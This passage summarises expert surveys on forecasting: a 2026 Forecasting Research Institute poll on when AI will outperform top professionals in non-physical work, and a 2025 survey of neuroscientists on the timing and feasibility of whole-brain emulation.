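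The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition under which AI must outdo a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Those dates are much later than the ones the companies give, but most of the sceptics in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 expected it to take centuries.

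In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists, whose median estimate for emulating a human brain was about 2125. They gave about a 40 per cent chance that anyone could, even in theory, make a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. Neuroscientists as a whole are probably more doubtful, because the three researchers work on brain preservation and people who think the idea absurd may not have replied.
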